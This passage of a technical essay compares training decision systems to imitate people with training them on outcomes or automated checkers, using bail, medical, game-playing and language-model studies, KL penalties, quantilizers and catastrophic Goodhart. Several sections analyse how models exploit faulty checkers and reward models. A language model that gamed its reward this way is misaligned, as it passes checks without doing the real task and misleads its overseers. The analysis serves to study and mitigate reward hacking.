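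G appears in both equations, so the model keeps any mistake in how the expert weighs the evidence. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a model of several judges will also reproduce their shared misconceptions. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual psychologists' inconsistency, much as majority voting does.

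In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared models of experts with models that used other weights. Four of his five examples include a weighted sum that researchers fitted to the outcomes and tested on new cases. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcome.

| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
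|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Comparing the second and last columns of figures is close to a fair test of the two training signals, because the models have the same form and use the same kinds of information. The models trained on outcomes did better in every comparison.

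The middle columns show that the experts' particular weights added little. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew weights at random, keeping only the direction of each variable's effect, and these random models did about as well as the models of experts. Most of the benefit came from knowing which variables mattered and in which direction, and adding them up consistently. Equal weights even beat the fitted weights in the three examples with students, where the samples contained only about a hundred people. Dawes says fitted weights are unreliable unless there are about 15 or 20 cases for each variable.

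He knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for models fitted to their judgments. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time.

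Dawes concludes that experts are good at noticing and coding relevant information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a model fitted to the features the doctors had recorded did.

### Predicting the judge and predicting the defendant

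Bail decisions allow a similar comparison with far more data. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so researchers could evaluate their decisions against a single outcome. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

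The researchers trained one model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant and another to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear. In the terms used for chess, the first estimates the human frequency h and the second estimates something like the action value Q. Both models used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex.

Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the outcome model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. A model that imitated the judges perfectly would also release about half of this group.

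As in Goldberg's study, the model of the judges made better decisions than the judges did. This is surprising because judges see things that the file leaves out, such as the defendant's manner or whether family members came to court, and this information should improve their decisions. The result suggests that judges often misread it or that their decisions vary for irrelevant reasons, such as mood. The outcome model could also correct mistakes that the judges shared.

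In the researchers' simulations, ranking defendants by predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The paper uses "crime" here to mean failing to appear in court, but arrests for other offences, including violent ones, also fell. The program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. However, no court tried the program, and the researchers had to work around a serious gap in the data to make their estimates.

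### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail records contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, because a jailed defendant can't miss a court date. This problem is known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as a form of censoring that affects many decisions to let people in or keep them out. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

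Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge notices something worrying about 400 of them and jails them.

| What the judge noticed | Defendants | Decision | Recorded failures to appear | Failures if all had been released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing worrying | 600 | Released | 60 | 60 |
| Something worrying | 400 | Jailed | No outcomes | 160 |
| Rate | | | 10% | 22% |

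A model trained on this record would predict a 10% risk for everyone, although the true average is 22% and the jailed defendants' risk is 40%. Its predictions would wrongly suggest that the judge had jailed 400 people for no reason. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes both an algorithm's predictions and its evaluation misleading.

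Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because the courts assigned cases almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90 and have the program jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, compared with the strict judges' 15. This method, called contraction, doesn't require guessing missing outcomes because the program only jails defendants whose outcomes are known.

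Contraction also can't test whether the program would be right to release someone whom even lenient judges jailed. The estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% required such releases, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar files. They then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than those released defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and proposes a more formal method that also uses differences between decision-makers.

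The same paper describes another solution, by De-Arteaga and colleagues. If many decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that the outcome would have been bad. Filling the gap with human consensus works well when experts agree for good reasons but fails when they share a mistake. For example, football coaches agreed about kicking on fourth down, so the method would have recorded the plays they didn't try as failures.

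The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test of whether decision-makers misjudge risk, which allows for information that only they have. If a judge releases people whenever their risk is below a fixed limit, the people she releases in one group can't be riskier on average than the people she jails in another, whatever she noticed in court. Researchers can use outcomes from more lenient judges to estimate an upper bound on the risk of those she jailed. If the people she released in one group failed to appear more often than the upper bound for those she jailed in another, she must be misjudging risk or applying different limits to different groups. Researchers using the test have to specify which characteristics may legitimately change the limit.

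UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied this approach to the New York data. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could explain. It is stronger evidence of error than the simulated gains, but less informative about how much a program would improve decisions.

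Some private information is useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in another US jurisdiction who could overrule a risk score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better. More data of the same kind can't fully solve the problem either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if decision-makers use information missing from the record, researchers can only bound how well an algorithm would perform. To get an exact figure, they have to assume that nothing important is missing and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

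A model trained on outcomes doesn't always have a large advantage over people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* discusses an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 online volunteers read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool that many US courts use. A replication gave nearly the same result, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other sets of cases. The difference was largest when the volunteers weren't told after each answer whether they were right. This is closer to the situation of judges, who learn the outcome months later, if at all.

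### Biased and inconsistent decisions in the record

A model trained to imitate biased decisions will be biased in the same way, but training on outcomes can have the opposite effect. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) uses the example of police searches, where officers learn whether someone was carrying contraband only if they search that person.

Suppose people in two groups are equally likely to carry contraband. In each group, half the people look suspicious to officers, and 30% of them carry contraband, compared with 10% of the rest. Biased officers search only the suspicious-looking people in group 1 but everyone in group 2, so they find contraband in 30% of searches in group 1 and 20% in group 2. A model that imitates the officers learns to search group 2 more, even though the groups are equally likely to carry contraband. A model trained on the search results, without access to the officers'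 suspicions, wrongly learns that group 2 is less likely to carry contraband and searches it less, which the paper calls bias reversal.

Inconsistent decisions can make outcome data more useful. A company that never interviews applicants from little-known colleges has no record of how they would have done. If hurried reviewers let a few through, those applicants' results can show that the company was wrong to exclude them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* models this effect mathematically and finds that an algorithm can overcome the bias in past decisions if those decisions were inconsistent enough. Removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions, so in most cases algorithms should reduce it rather than eliminate it. In the paper's field experiment on hiring software engineers, the candidates chosen by an algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive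 an offer.

Goldberg's models, trained to imitate psychologists, improved on them by removing their inconsistency, but a model trained on outcomes needs inconsistency in the decisions it learns from. If similar cases all received the same decision, the record would contain no outcomes for the alternative. In the bail study, differences between lenient and strict judges provided the necessary variation.

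### Which patients to test for a heart attack

Doctors in emergency departments decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery. For *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested. The model predicted whether the test would lead to treatment for a blockage, such as a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open.

Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these tests rarely found anything. They also failed to test many high-risk patients, who later had heart attacks or died at high rates. Excessive caution or payment for each test could explain the overtesting, but neither easily explains both overtesting and undertesting at the same hospital.

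Untested patients have no test results, so the study faced the same problem as the bail research. Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with it by looking at what happened to these patients later, and by comparing shifts of staff that tested more with shifts that tested less. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during a shift that tested more had better outcomes, which suggests that the extra tests helped them.

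The researchers also modelled the doctors' decisions and found that doctors appeared to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to typical signs of a heart attack, such as chest pain. A system trained to imitate the doctors' testing decisions would learn the same habits and miss many of the same patients.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Sometimes the patient can supply the label instead of the doctor. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale in the 1950s from studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss some of the damage.

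In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The images therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. Training a network to reproduce the grades would have done little to teach it that information.

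Reported pain is also an imperfect check, because people describe the same pain differently. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays. A network that predicts pain could use race to predict more pain for Black patients, whether or not their knees were damaged. Predicting differences in pain among patients of the same race is therefore more convincing evidence that the network detects knee damage than its effect on the gap between groups.

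### The AI Clinician

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, involves a series of decisions, unlike the single decision in each of the bail and heart studies. Doctors in intensive care give patients fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for choosing these doses.

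The researchers used records of 17,083 stays in intensive care, divided into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses, with five levels of each. The system received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died. It used the records to estimate the value of each treatment for each group, then recommended the best one. In a separate collection of hospital records, patients were least likely to die when their doctors had happened to give the recommended doses, and more likely to die the further the doses were from the recommendation.

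This pattern doesn't establish that the recommendations were better. Doctors give very large doses to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment. Mortality will therefore be higher among patients whose doses were far from almost any moderate recommendation. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, also from 2018, Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality in the same way for a policy that chose doses at random and one that gave no treatment, and found similar curves.

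A more formal method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. For a patient treated over several steps, the weight is

w = π(a₁|s₁)/h(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/h(a₂|s₂) × …

where π is the new policy and h is the frequency with which doctors chose that treatment. If the policy always recommends one treatment, a single departure by the doctor reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors follow the recommendation 30% of the time at each step, independently. Over ten steps, the chance of a complete match is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Among 17,083 patients, the expected number of complete matches is 0.1. Researchers can soften the policy so that partial matches count, but a few patients may still dominate the estimate.

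The method also requires the records to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's chance of survival. Neither problem arose for the chess programs, because they could try a new move and see the result. A hospital would need a clinical trial to do the same.

### Cost as a measure of need

Even a complete and accurate record may measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

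At the same level of health, however, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Enrolling people according to their health instead would have raised the share of Black patients among automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

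The researchers then trained models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors could also refer patients to the programme, but their referrals corrected only a small part of the bias.

Medical cost, when used as an outcome, partly reflects human choices, such as which tests doctors ordered and which patients they referred to specialists, so a model that predicts cost partly imitates those choices. Rearrest, a common measure of crime in bail research, has a similar weakness because it depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on who commits offences.

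### Trials and deployments since 2025

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned patients between a model trained on clinicians' decisions and the same model trained on outcomes. Recent studies instead compare outcome-trained systems with clinicians.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) addresses a narrower question about sepsis treatment, namely when doctors should add vasopressin to the usual drug. The system learned from 3,608 patients. In the test data, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose doctors had acted as the system recommended had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Many more patients' treatment matched the recommendation than in the AI Clinician's data, because the decision was yes or no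 rather than a choice among 25 dose combinations. But the study still relied on records of doctors' choices, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain some or all of the result.

Breast cancer screening has stronger evidence, from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, a program trained on mammograms with biopsy-confirmed cancers decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without the program. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the first group and 5.0 in the second, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the first.

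Screening has selective labels too, since doctors perform biopsies only when a scan looks suspicious. A missed cancer leaves no biopsy result, but it may cause symptoms before the next screening. The MASAI researchers counted these later cancers and in January 2026 reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the program's group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was evidence that the program detected more cancers without missing more of those that soon cause symptoms.

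## How to weight the two signals

Engineers who have both a record of human choices and a checker can combine them. A common method rewards the system for its score from the checker and penalizes it for departing from a policy learned from people, called the anchor policy. The size of the penalty is set by a number, λ (lambda). Raising λ from near zero to a very large value moves the system from following the checker to imitating people.

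### The standard compromise

For a single situation, the objective is the expected action value minus λ times the KL divergence from the policy to the human frequencies:

F(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/h(a))

In practice the checker's score takes the place of Q. The best policy multiplies each human frequency by a factor that grows with the action's value:

π*(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

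Here Z is the sum of h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for Q:

Q(a) = λ · log(π*(a)/h(a)) + λ · log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels h(a) and leaves

F(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so any other policy falls short of the maximum by λ times its divergence from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same result for a chain of decisions, where the divergences at each step add up. Swamy and colleagues' formula, which rewards variety as well as a high score, is the special case in which λ is 1 and h is the same for every answer.

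The odds of choosing one action over another are the human odds times exp(difference in value/λ), so an advantage of λ multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7. In the three-move chess position, people prefer A to B by two to one, but B's winning chance is 0.08 higher. With λ = 0.1, that advantage multiplies B's odds by 2.2, which puts it slightly ahead of A.

An action that people never choose keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. The combined policy will prefer a rare action only if its advantage is large or λ is small. Suppose one backgammon player in a thousand would have found TD-Gammon's 4-4 play from the 1988 final, and the rest would have made the experts' play. The program's play was better by nearly 0.1 points, so the combined policy would prefer it only if λ were below about 0.014 points. A λ that small would also promote any other one-in-a-thousand play that the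 checker overrated by 0.1 points.

### How much to trust the checker

The table applies the formula to the three-move position, first with a correct checker and then with the faulty one that scores C at 0.70 instead of 0.20. All the winning chances are the true values. The last two columns average the two cases, assuming the fault appears in 10% or 30% of such positions and nobody can tell which ones.

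| λ | Correct checker | Faulty checker | Fault in 10% | Fault in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.577 | 0.203 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| 0.1 | 0.541 | 0.416 | 0.528 | 0.503 |
| 0.2 | 0.527 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.485 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Pure imitation | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

Of these settings, 0.02 is best if the fault appears in 10% of positions, and 0.2 is best if it appears in 30%. The best setting changes from 0.02 to 0.1 at a fault rate of about 15%, and from 0.1 to 0.2 at about 22%. Pure imitation becomes best only when the checker is wrong about two times in three. In this example, a fairly unreliable checker is therefore still worth using if the anchor is strong enough.

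The anchor helps here because people rarely play C. If most people also overrated C, the human frequencies and the faulty score would push the policy in the same direction, and no value of λ would help. The right setting therefore depends on both how often the checker is wrong and whether people make the same mistakes. Engineers who know where a checker is weak could also use a larger λ there.

### Search as a compromise with the anchor

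AlphaGo Zero's search makes a similar compromise, although its designers didn't derive it that way. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits in such a search approximately maximise the expected value minus λ times a KL divergence from the network's policy. For a search with N simulations and k legal moves,

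λ = c · √N / (k + N)

where c is the constant in the search's bonus formula. In the earlier example with 1,600 simulations, c = 1 and three moves, λ is 0.025. Multiplying the number of simulations by four roughly halves λ, so the search relies less on the network's policy as it gathers more evidence. That is sensible if longer searches give better values, but it also weakens the anchor when the values share an error that searching doesn't remove.

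The search measures the divergence in the reverse direction, from the anchor P to the policy. This changes the solution to

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For the earlier example, this formula gives the same 9%, 91% and 0.3% as the visit counts.

The direction matters most for rare actions. In the standard form, the penalty for an action grows without limit as its frequency among human choices approaches zero. In the reversed form, an action that people never choose is penalized only for the probability it takes from the other actions. Suppose people play A two-thirds of the time, B one-third, and C never, and the faulty checker scores C at 0.70. With λ = 0.1, a policy trained with the standard form never plays C, but one trained with the reversed form plays it 39% of the time. The reversed form is therefore a weaker safeguard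 against a checker that gives too high a score to something no person would do.

Jacob and colleagues used this kind of search to make play both strong and humanlike. In chess, they searched with three of the original Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million games. In Go, they trained a network on roughly 73,000 professional games. Each search ran 50 simulations. The table shows how often the search's top choice matched the human move.

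| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A small c gives the values more weight. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, c = 2 corresponds to a λ of about 0.18. The best setting was 5 for the weaker chess players and 2 for the stronger ones, which suggests that stronger players respond to smaller differences in value. At c = 0.5, the search predicted every group's moves less accurately than the network alone did. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who used a chess engine's standard settings, concluded that search makes predictions of human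 moves less accurate.

To measure strength, the researchers had the search play 1,000 games at each setting against the same network without search. Most settings improved both strength and prediction, and some won more than 90% of their games while still predicting human moves better than the network alone. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, which is about the same as the gap between Maia and the 1900-rated players it imitates. But the researchers didn't test these versions against people. Both sides also sampled their moves, so part of the lead could come from the search concentrating probability on fewer moves, as a low temperature does.

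These results came from combining Maia's policy, which predicts the next move, with its value estimate, which predicts who will win when people play on. Both were learned from the same human games, and only the rules added information from outside the human record. The experiment therefore shows that the outcomes of human games contain information that predicting the next move misses, but it doesn't show how well the method works with an engine's values. Engine values might make the player stronger and less human, since they assume much better play afterwards. Jacob and colleagues also reported gains in strength from human anchors in Diplomacy and Hanabi, games in which cooperation matters.

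### Which policy should guide a search

In a search, an anchor also determines which moves are explored first. DeepMind's 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo compared two policy networks in this role. The researchers trained one to predict human experts' moves, then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning on games against earlier versions of itself. Without search, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. But AlphaGo played better when the original network guided its search. The researchers suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

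The three-move position shows how a concentrated policy can hurt a search. Suppose a policy trained to win mistakenly gives A 98%, and B and C 1% each. After 50 simulations with c = 1, Grill and colleagues' formula gives B only 21% of the visits. With the human frequencies as the anchor, B gets 63%. A longer search would correct the overconfident policy, but a search has to make such corrections at thousands of positions, most of which it visits only a few times.

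In the 2016 comparison, AlphaGo did better when it judged positions with a value network trained on the improved network's self-play games than with one based on the human-trained network. The strongest version therefore used human choices to propose moves and the results of self-play games to evaluate them.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a policy can guide search well without learning from human games. Its policy learned to match how often the search visited each move, so a move that the search found nearly as good as the best could keep a fair share of the probability. Silver and colleagues rated this policy at 3,055 Elo without search. That is close to the 3,144 they gave AlphaGo Fan with its full search, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The 2016 result is therefore best read as a warning about policies trained only to win, not about self-play in general. AlphaGo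 Zero also had a better network design and better value estimates, so its strength alone can't show which policy would guide the same search best.

### Letting the anchor fade

At the start of training, a system's own estimates of value are poor and human choices are a good guide. Later, its estimates may be better than the judgment of the people who supplied the data. This is a reason to give imitation a large weight at first and reduce it over time.

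*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester et al., 2018) combined the two signals on 42 Atari video games. The system first trained only on recorded human play. It learned action values from the game's score, with an extra penalty unless the human's action had a higher value than every other action by a set margin. Without the penalty, the values of actions the player never tried could have been almost anything. The system then played for itself and trained on a mixture of its own games and the human ones, with the penalty applied only to the human games. As it played more, the human games became a smaller part of the mixture.

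A similar system without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with the system that learned from them. The system that learned from demonstrations also surpassed the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, so early imitation had not limited it to its teachers' level.

Engineers can also reduce the weight on imitation in some situations before others. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a method by Nair and colleagues that ignores a demonstration wherever the system's estimates predict that it will do better than the demonstrator. This works well when the checker is accurate, but when it is faulty, the method drops the human example precisely where the checker overrates an alternative. Carey points out that neither this method nor the one by Hester and colleagues was designed to deal with errors in the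 reward.

Other systems stay anchored to human play throughout training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began with policies learned from people, and a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from them during self-play. Jacob and colleagues note that its designers wanted the penalty to help exploration and keep the program's strategies varied, the same benefit that human moves gave AlphaGo's search.

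### Why some language models train without the penalty

In October 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models had trained with a KL penalty. Since then, several published recipes for training on verifiable rewards have weakened or removed it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a small KL coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference policy with the current model. After the first replacement, the reference was no longer the network that had only imitated text. ProRL also reset its reference policy periodically, because the penalty otherwise came to dominate training.

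*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, leaves out the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of thought can move far from its starting point and needn't be held near it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty was meant to protect learned reward models, which are accurate only for answers like those they were trained on. A program with fixed rules doesn't have this weakness. Leaving out the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed to run a second network. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) says that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty or none can work well for mathematics.

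The formula shows why a penalty hinders long solutions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, no change can raise the reward by more than 1, so the total divergence of the best policy can't exceed 1/λ. Small changes to thousands of tokens can add up to that limit. The argument about fixed rules is weaker, because models can exploit fixed programs too, as they did with Egashira and colleagues' "python" checker.

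A penalty can offer protection when rewards are pass-or-fail. Every answer that always passes gets the same factor, exp(1/λ), so these answers keep the odds they had relative to each other before training. Suppose the earlier checker always passes one wrong answer, and the model starts out giving right answers 333 times as often as that one. If right answers also always pass, the best policy keeps the ratio at 333 to 1 for every λ above zero. Without a penalty, the training objective doesn't favor right answers over the wrong one, because both earn the maximum reward.

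The protection weakens if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. If they pass 95% of the time, the wrong answer gains by a factor of exp(0.05/λ):

| λ | Right answers for each exploiting answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.015 |

Halving λ from 0.01 to 0.005 changes the policy from mostly right to almost always exploiting the fault. A penalty that looks harmless in tests may therefore be far too weak to prevent reward hacking.

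### Quantilizers

A different method, quantilization, puts a firm limit on how far a system can favour any action. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies with which people choose those actions. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best-scored tenth of what people would do. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best-scored action that anyone would take.

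The safety guarantee takes one line to derive. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the human distribution multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

π(a) ≤ h(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, where c is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ h(a) · c(a)

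A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as a person would, even if nobody has specified what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as a person would make it would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. The highest expected score within this limit comes from raising the top-scored actions to it, as a quantilizer does.

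In the three-move position, quantilizers do better than the KL penalty:

| Method | Correct checker | Faulty checker | Fault in 10% | Fault in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.577 | 0.203 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.527 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.530 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.567 | 0.542 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.580 | 0.200 | 0.542 | 0.466 |

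A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores. It can switch fully from A to B for an advantage of 0.08, but with q = 0.3 it can't play C more than a third of the time, however much the checker overrates it. A KL penalty weak enough to favour B strongly is also too weak to counter C's exaggerated score. The example somewhat favours the quantilizer, because people happen to play B exactly 30% of the time. Ignoring the size of the differences can also be a disadvantage, since a quantilizer would switch away from a popular move even for an advantage of 0.0001, which might be noise.

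Keeping the best of n sampled answers, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of over-optimisation, gives a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample. The expected harm from the best of ten is therefore at most ten times that from a single sample.

The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. If a chess program quantilizes each of 40 moves separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of moves can become up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as in human play. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of moves that are harmless alone. If the harms of separate moves just add up, the total is still at most twice the human level. Ranking whole sequences instead of single moves restores the original limit, but the system needs a way to sample and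 score them. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly if ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

Carey showed that the guarantee is useful when the score leaves out only harms. If the average harm of human actions is at most k, a quantilizer's true result is then at least its expected score minus k/q. This argument fails if the score may also leave out unlimited benefits, because large benefits could offset large harms in the human average, and a quantilizer might multiply the harms while losing the benefits.

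Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers scored unintended points. Systems trained only on the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers.

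A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of examples may explain the worse results, because these quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scored human attempts. The top 1% of the data is about 38 attempts for hopping, nine for the car and four for pinball.

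### Scores with extreme errors

A KL penalty limits how much a policy changes on average, but even a small change can exploit the checker's errors if they are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true quality and an error, and shows that the result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A tail is light if the chance of an error above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as t grows, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

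The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the original but produces a score above t with probability 10/t. This raises the average score by at least about 10, since a fraction 10/t of the answers gain at least t. The table shows the KL divergence from the original policy if the original probability of a score above t was 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or exp(−t) (a light tail).

| Extreme score t | How often the new policy reaches it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
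|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score stays the same. A limit on KL divergence therefore can't prevent the policy from getting a huge score by exploiting rare errors. True quality hardly changes, because the policy gives its usual answers nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that training produces no real improvement. They don't claim that the policy must become worse than the original.

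If the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality, without limit if quality has no upper bound. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose only mediocre answers receive wrong scores, some too high and some too low, with the errors averaging zero at every level of quality. The highest scores can then belong mostly to mediocre answers, and strong optimisation selects those.

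Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, which would not be worthwhile for a policy under a KL penalty. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

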